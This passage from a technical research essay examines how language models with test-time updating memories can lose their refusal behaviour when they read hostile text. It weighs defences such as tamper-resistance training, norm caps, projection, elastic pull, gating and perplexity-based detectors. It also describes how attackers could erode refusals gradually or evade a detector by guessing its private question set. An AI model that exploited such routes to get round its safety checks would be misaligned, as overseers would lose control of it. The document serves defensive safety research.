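To trace a loss back through every update, the training software needs the memory's state at each one. Suppose one layer has 32 memories, each a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. One state then takes about a megabyte, and the states for a stream of 100,000 tokens take about 105 gigabytes for that layer alone. The software can instead save every thousandth state and recompute the others as needed. This cuts the storage to just over a gigabyte per layer but means running the updates twice.

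Long chains of updates can also be unstable. Tandon and colleagues found that an inner step based on a single token can easily make the gradients explode. This is one reason they update in batches, which turns a context of 128,000 tokens into about 128 updates. They also keep the attention layers fixed in the inner loop, because updating them there destabilised the outer loop.

Truncation takes less compute. The memory carries on from one segment of text to the next, but the gradient goes back only a limited distance, so the method handles slow erosion poorly. For example, the one-number memory with β = 0.001 turns negative at update 693. If the gradient goes back only 100 updates, the correction for β has the right sign but only about a seventh of its full size, and the starting state gets no correction. Fast learning lowers the task loss, so the task loss could easily outweigh such a weak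 correction.

TAR uses a more drastic shortcut, treating the change that an attack makes to the weights as fixed. It calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, which avoids taking gradients of gradients. Tamirisa and colleagues also score the model at points during a single 64-step attack, so they can use it as many attacks of different lengths. Even so, training a model with eight billion parameters took eight large graphics processors.

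For an inner memory, this shortcut would defeat the purpose of the training, because treating the total change to the memory as fixed ignores how that change depends on φ. After 20 hostile updates with β = 0.1, the true effect of β on M is −5.4, but the shortcut computes it as zero. It also computes the effect of M_0 as 1, when it is really 0.12. Training would then adjust the starting state and the layers that read the memory, but the key and value projections and the gates would get no correction for what they had written.

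A milder approximation keeps the direct effect of φ on each write and ignores only how one write affects the next. In the same example it gives −17.6 for β, which is about three times too large but has the right sign. Experiments are needed to determine whether that is good enough in a model with dozens of layers.

### Preserving useful learning

If λ is very large, this objective favors a memory that never writes anything. To prevent that, the task loss must measure what the model can do after reading. TAR's equivalent term would not be enough, because it preserves the original model's predictions and internal representations on ordinary text, and training computes it before any simulated attack. It therefore protects what the model already knows but not its ability to learn.

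Training for tamper resistance can make a model considerably less useful. With TAR, accuracy on ordinary subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised the weight on tamper resistance from 1 to 4 in the biosecurity model, accuracy after attacks fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but accuracy on ordinary subjects also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%, a loss of more than 1.5 points for each point of extra protection.

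Protection and learning can coexist, at least when the new material is far from what the training protects. After fine-tuning on economics texts, the biosecurity model's accuracy in economics rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on the dangerous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The retention term in Automated Continual Learning also did little or no harm to learning new tasks. Teaching biology to a model with a biosecurity safeguard would be a harder test, and the oversensitivity that Qi and colleagues found suggests that TAR would do badly on it.

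### Testing beyond the trained length

Training streams will nearly always be shorter than the longest streams in use, and the evidence on what happens past the training length is mixed. Defences trained on 16 simulated steps in BERT-tiny and 64 in Llama kept working for several hundred steps or more, at least against some attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the simulated length from 8 to 64 steps and found that longer simulations gave longer-lasting protection. However, the rule that Irie and colleagues trained got steadily worse beyond five tasks. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the learning curve for harmful examples but never tested prompts longer than those in their training data.

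A smooth safety loss, one that depends on how strongly the model prefers refusing, helps somewhat. With β = 0.001, the model with the one-number memory still refuses at update 500, so a pass-or-fail score would not show that its preference for refusing has weakened. The smooth loss would already have risen by then, and would lower β before the model failed.

Developers could also lengthen the streams as training goes on and reserve the longest ones for tests. If a model trains on streams of up to 50,000 tokens, tests at 100,000 and 500,000 would show how quickly the protection fades. The reserved streams should also include languages and document types not used in training, and attacks by people who know how the training worked. Developers should run each attack several times and report the worst result alongside the average. If the protection fades soon after the trained length, they could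 shorten the context, clear the memory more often or set a fixed limit on memory writes.

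## Limiting what the memory can write

Training may fail to make the update rule safe, and a developer may learn of the failure only after an attacker has exploited it. A fixed limit on the memory is a useful backup because it applies whatever the value of φ. The software that runs the model enforces the limit at each update without judging whether the text is harmful, so any such limit also prevents some harmless learning.

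### Clearing the memory

The simplest limit is to reset the memory to W_0 regularly, as the models in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) do between sequences. This guarantees that no change to the memory passes from one conversation to the next, but it also erases everything useful the memory learned. The guarantee covers only the memory. If the service keeps the transcript and has the model reread it the next day, the model will rebuild much the same memory, including what it learned from any hostile passages.

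Clearing the memory often enough can also limit the damage within a conversation. How often depends on the step size β. In the one-number memory, the refusal lasts six updates with β = 0.1 but 692 with β = 0.001. To clear the memory in time, a developer would need to know the largest β that any text could produce, which a hard ceiling on the gate would provide. If a model needs its memory to keep following the system prompt, resetting the memory to its state just after that prompt would be better than resetting it to W_0.

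### Capping the distance from W_0

The software could instead let the memory change freely up to a fixed distance from W_0. Suppose the memory is a matrix W, and the model refuses a harmful request when the score

s(W) = aᵀWq

is positive. Here q is the query, with length at most 1, and a is a vector of length 1 that picks out the part of the memory's output that drives refusal. The read-out is linear because the score is just a weighted sum of the memory's outputs. Let the safety margin m be the lowest score that any harmful request gets from W_0.

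If the memory has changed by D = W_t − W_0, the score has changed by aᵀDq, and

|aᵀDq| ≤ ‖a‖ · ‖D‖ · ‖q‖ ≤ ‖D‖

The score is therefore at least m − ‖D‖. As long as ‖D‖ stays below m, the model still refuses, regardless of how many updates it has made or what it has read. To enforce this, the software shrinks D whenever its norm exceeds a cap set just below m.

How much this limits learning depends on the norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. D needs a Frobenius norm of at least 1 to store a fact under a key of length 1 when the memory's current output is wrong by a distance of 1. Storing n such facts with perpendicular keys requires a norm of at least √n, so a margin of 5 leaves room for fewer than 25 facts.

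The inequality also holds for the spectral norm, the most that D can stretch a vector of length 1, which is often much smaller. If the corrections to the output are also perpendicular to one another, the spectral norm stays at 1 however many facts the memory stores. A memory of 128 by 128 numbers could then hold 128 facts under the same cap. The spectral norm grows when many writes push the output in the same direction, as writes from a hostile text would, so it seems the better norm to cap.

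Either cap is stricter than ordinary text requires. In a memory of that size, a random change with a Frobenius norm of 5 typically moves the score by only about 0.04 (5/128), so the cap blocks a lot of learning that would never have affected the refusal.

Hard caps on the memory's weights are also unusual. *It's All Connected* (2025), which places many memory designs in a common framework, reports that almost all earlier work lets these weights take any value. The simple bound does not cover the whole network in a real model, because the layers after the memory are not linear and q may depend on other memories that are changing too.

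The certified regions that Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling compute work for nonlinear networks. Each weight gets an interval, and if an update takes a weight outside its interval, the software moves it back to the nearest end. But the bounds used to compute these intervals get looser as networks get deeper and wider, which can leave the early layers almost unable to change. The experiments used small image networks, the last layer of a larger one, and classifiers that take a language model's embeddings as input.

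A larger region did not always leave more room to learn. As the optimiser enlarged the region, it mostly added space for weights that had little effect on the output. The regions that worked best for a new task appeared early in the process.

### Blocking protected directions

Since the score depends on the memory's output only along a, the software could block changes in that direction and allow all others. If Δ_t is the change that the update rule proposes, including any forgetting, the software applies

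W_t = W_(t−1) + (I − aaᵀ)Δ_t

Multiplying both sides by aᵀ removes the last term, so aᵀW_t equals aᵀW_0 after any number of updates, and the score for any given query never changes. This guarantee is stronger than the cap's, and updates can still change the other 127 of the 128 dimensions of the memory's output.

A developer could also block writes under the keys that harmful requests produce. That would keep the memory's entire output for those requests from changing, but it would also hinder learning about related subjects. If a question about drug safety has a key with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a protected key, only 36% (1 − 0.8²) of each correction takes effect.

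All of this assumes that refusal depends on a few directions that the developer can find. Several methods for ordinary fine-tuning make a similar assumption. *RefusalGuard* (2026) penalizes any change to the model's hidden states within a "refusal subspace". In tests on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three sets of harmful requests, this reduced successful attacks more than the other methods compared.

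*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) splits each update into a part that affects alignment and a part for the new task, and restrains the first more tightly. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) combines a safety-sensitive subspace with a second subspace meant to resist harmful changes.

The directions might go out of date as a model changes. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) computes them once, from the original version of a model that screens for harmful content, and keeps them fixed throughout fine-tuning. Fixed directions may suit an inner memory better than they suit ordinary fine-tuning, because the slow weights that read the memory do not change during use.

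Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) present the main evidence against the approach in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on maths problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in. They then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the main directions in which alignment training had moved the model. This made the models less harmful, but it also hurt their maths more than removing random directions did. The supposed safety directions seem to be directions in which any training has a large effect.

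A developer could also get some of the benefit by shrinking the whole update. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared projection with an equal amount of shrinking on Llama-3.1-8B. Projection restored refusals better after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but no better against attackers who had adapted to the defence.

These results concern weight changes across a whole network. For a single memory layer, the narrower question is whether refusal in later layers depends on a few of the memory layer's output directions, and nobody appears to have tested that. Until someone does, projection looks more promising against accidental drift than against a determined attacker.

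### Pulling the memory back

Instead of blocking a change, the software can undo part of it at every step. Let α now be the strength of a pull towards the starting value M_0 = 1, while hostile text pushes the one-number memory towards −1 with strength β:

M_n = M_(n−1) + α(1 − M_(n−1)) + β(−1 − M_(n−1))

The memory stops moving when the pull and the push cancel, that is, when α(1 − M) = β(1 + M). Solving for M gives the value at which it settles:

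M* = (α − β)/(α + β)

This is positive only if α exceeds β. Without the pull, the memory always ended up near −1. A strong enough pull makes the refusal last indefinitely, while one slightly too weak only delays the failure. The table uses β = 0.1, and its last column shows how far harmless text with the same β could move another number from its starting value towards a new one.

| Pull α | M settles at | Update at which M turns negative | Most that harmless text can change its number |
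|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 7 | 100% |
| 0.05 | −0.33 | 9 | 67% |
| 0.09 | −0.05 | 15 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | Never | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Never | 20% |

Any uniform pull strong enough to protect the refusal therefore keeps the memory from moving even halfway towards a harmless fact that arrives with the same β. It also erases the fact quickly once the text moves on. With α = 0.2, more than half of it is gone after four updates. Many models already have such a pull, because a forgetting gate pulls the memory towards zero, where most matrix memories start.

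The drawback would be smaller if the pull were strong only for weights that matter to safety. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varies the pull by weight, adapting elastic weight consolidation, an older method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. After each chunk of input, every weight moves back towards an anchor by an amount that depends on its estimated importance and its distance from the anchor.

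The experiment used a model that reconstructs moving scenes from images. With the input in four chunks, image quality was 26.9 dB without the pull and 28.3 dB with a pull towards the fixed starting weights, W_0. A pull towards W_0 can therefore improve performance, at least where unrestrained updates cause overfitting. The experiment did not test safety, and it estimated each weight's importance from the size of recent updates, which does not measure how much the weight matters for refusals.

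Quality was best, at about 29.9 dB, when the anchor was a moving average of the memory's own past states. This would be a bad choice for safety, because the anchor follows the memory. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a fixed anchor keeps M positive forever. If the anchor instead moves 1% of the way towards M at each update, M turns negative after about 95 updates and eventually approaches −1.

To make the pull protect refusals, a developer could measure importance on harmful requests before release, then keep both the importance values and the anchor fixed. Chan raises a similar idea in the slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, asking whether elastic weight consolidation could give a model a module of unchanging core beliefs.

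The pull probably also has to be present during training. When Ma and colleagues trained their model on single chunks, where the pull has almost no effect, and then ran it on four chunks, quality dropped to 22.0 dB.

### Choosing what to write

Unlike caps and pulls, which treat all text alike, a gate can limit some writes more than others, but how well it does so depends on its training. In a podcast interview about *Nested Learning*, Ali Behrouz, lead author of Titans, argues that input-dependent learning rates can filter out some bad input. Noise or an adversarial passage may produce a large gradient because it is unlike anything the model has read. A learned step size can shrink the write when the passage is irrelevant. But Behrouz concedes that such methods are "not super effective" in a severely adversarial environment. That seems right, since an attacker can make hostile text look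 relevant.

Ordinary fine-tuning provides some evidence that training examples with large gradients can weaken safety training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), these examples did the most to return models to their pretrained behaviour. Leaving them out preserved safety strongly in Qwen models and modestly in Llama-3.1. Titans does nearly the opposite, because a larger gradient produces a larger write to memory. Limiting the size of each write would be a compromise, but it could also restrict the learning of important new facts, which tend to be surprising and so produce large gradients.

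Researchers have tested selective writing during use for accuracy and efficiency, but apparently not for safety. The Select-TTT method of Wu and colleagues multiplies each write by a number that reflects how relevant the passage is to the user's question. The multipliers average about 1 and cannot exceed 10. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method raised accuracy on questions about long chat histories from 33.6% to 37.4%. Without the upper limit, accuracy was 34.6%, so limiting individual writes can improve accuracy.

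Strengthening the passages relevant to a question could be dangerous when the question is harmful, because those passages help to answer it.

*Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) limits the number of updates and reserves them for the chunks of text most likely to be useful. The method needed a quarter as many gradient steps as a uniform schedule, with similar or better results on tasks where the relevant information is sparse. For safety, such a limit helps when combined with a limit on the size of each write. If the memory makes at most n changes, each with a norm of at most s, it can move no further than ns from W_0. The refusal in the linear example is then safe if ns is below m, provided that forgetting counts as a change.

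Behrouz thinks it is better to filter knowledge as it moves from fast memory to slower, more persistent parts of the model. In his example, a beginner with a bad painting teacher will learn the wrong technique at first, having nothing to compare it with. After practice, feedback from others and some research, the beginner can recognise the mistake before it becomes lasting knowledge. He suggests that a model could handle human feedback the same way, first learning from it and then moving the lesson into slower components.

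A filter at this stage has more time than a gate and can consider a whole session at once. But it can't protect the conversation in progress, and anything harmful that gets through will last longer. In Behrouz's *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), the model makes such a transfer by distilling recent knowledge into slower parameters, then trains on text it has generated. The reported gains are in capabilities such as understanding long texts and reasoning from a few examples. If the recent knowledge is corrupt, the model would be distilling from a corrupted version of itself, so the filter would need some outside check.

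When the interviewer asked how to prevent a model's values from drifting as it learns, Behrouz said he had no "very concrete idea" of how to do it.

### Detecting a harmful update

Another option is to let the update happen, check its effect, and undo it if necessary. Antonelli and colleagues designed a detector for this that works without examining the user's data. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each paired with a target answer. If an update has made the model more likely to answer harmful questions, it should assign those target answers higher probability, so their perplexity should fall.

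For each question i, the detector computes the drop in perplexity between the old weights θ and the updated weights θ′:

D_i = PPL_θ(answer_i) − PPL_θ′(answer_i)

It then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get Cohen's d, a measure of effect size. The provider rejects the update if d exceeds a threshold chosen for that model. For example, an average drop of 6 with a standard deviation of 10 gives d = 0.6, which is above the threshold for Llama3 8B (0.56) but below that for Gemma 7B (0.66). The provider uses a second private set, of 100 maths questions with the original model's answers, to check whether the update has changed harmless predictions too.

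The researchers tested the detector on four models with up to eight billion parameters, after five gradient steps on either harmful or harmless examples. They set the thresholds on half of the updates and tested on the other half. The detector caught every harmful update and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. The test half had only about 50 harmful updates per model, so a true detection rate of 95% for any one model could still produce that result.

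Antonelli and colleagues doubt that the detector would withstand attackers who adapt to it. An attacker who guessed the private questions, or who penalised changes in perplexity on a similar public set, could probably evade it. The questions may be easy to guess if providers closely copy the experiment, whose harmful questions came from a public benchmark. The researchers leave stronger detectors to future work and argue that robust protection will need "dynamic alignment", meaning training that accounts for updates during use.

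The test also covered only updates on examples chosen by the user. Training on the prompt alone, which is closer to what an inner memory does, had a weaker effect on safety in the main experiments and might be harder to detect.

A provider could apply the detector to an inner memory by comparing the model's perplexity with W_t against its perplexity with W_0, using copies so that the test questions don't change the memory. Comparing each state with the one at the previous check could miss slow erosion, because each change might stay under the threshold. Checking after every token would take far too much compute, but a check before saving the memory looks feasible.

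### Repeating alignment training

A developer could also accept that the memory will drift and repeat the alignment training from time to time. The model could still become misaligned between rounds, and even right after a round, the developer would have only test results as evidence that it is aligned. Chan considers post-training with reinforcement learning too expensive to repeat continually.

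If the new round changes the slow weights, it could spoil saved memories. The keys in those memories came from the old projections, so queries from the new projections may not match them. The service might then have to clear all saved memories or rebuild them from stored text.

It would take less work to leave the slow weights alone and have the model regularly read examples of refusals, which would enter the memory like any other text. In the one-number memory with β = 0.1, one safe update after each hostile one is not quite enough, because M ends up alternating between about 0.05 and −0.05 and the model complies after every hostile update. With two safe updates for each hostile one, M never falls below 0.26, but two-thirds of all updates go to repeating refusals.

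Full retraining can also make a model less capable. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) tries to prevent this by applying projection in reverse. It estimates which directions in the weights matter for general ability and removes them from each safety update. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right that safety and usefulness share the same directions, removing them would also make the safety update less effective.
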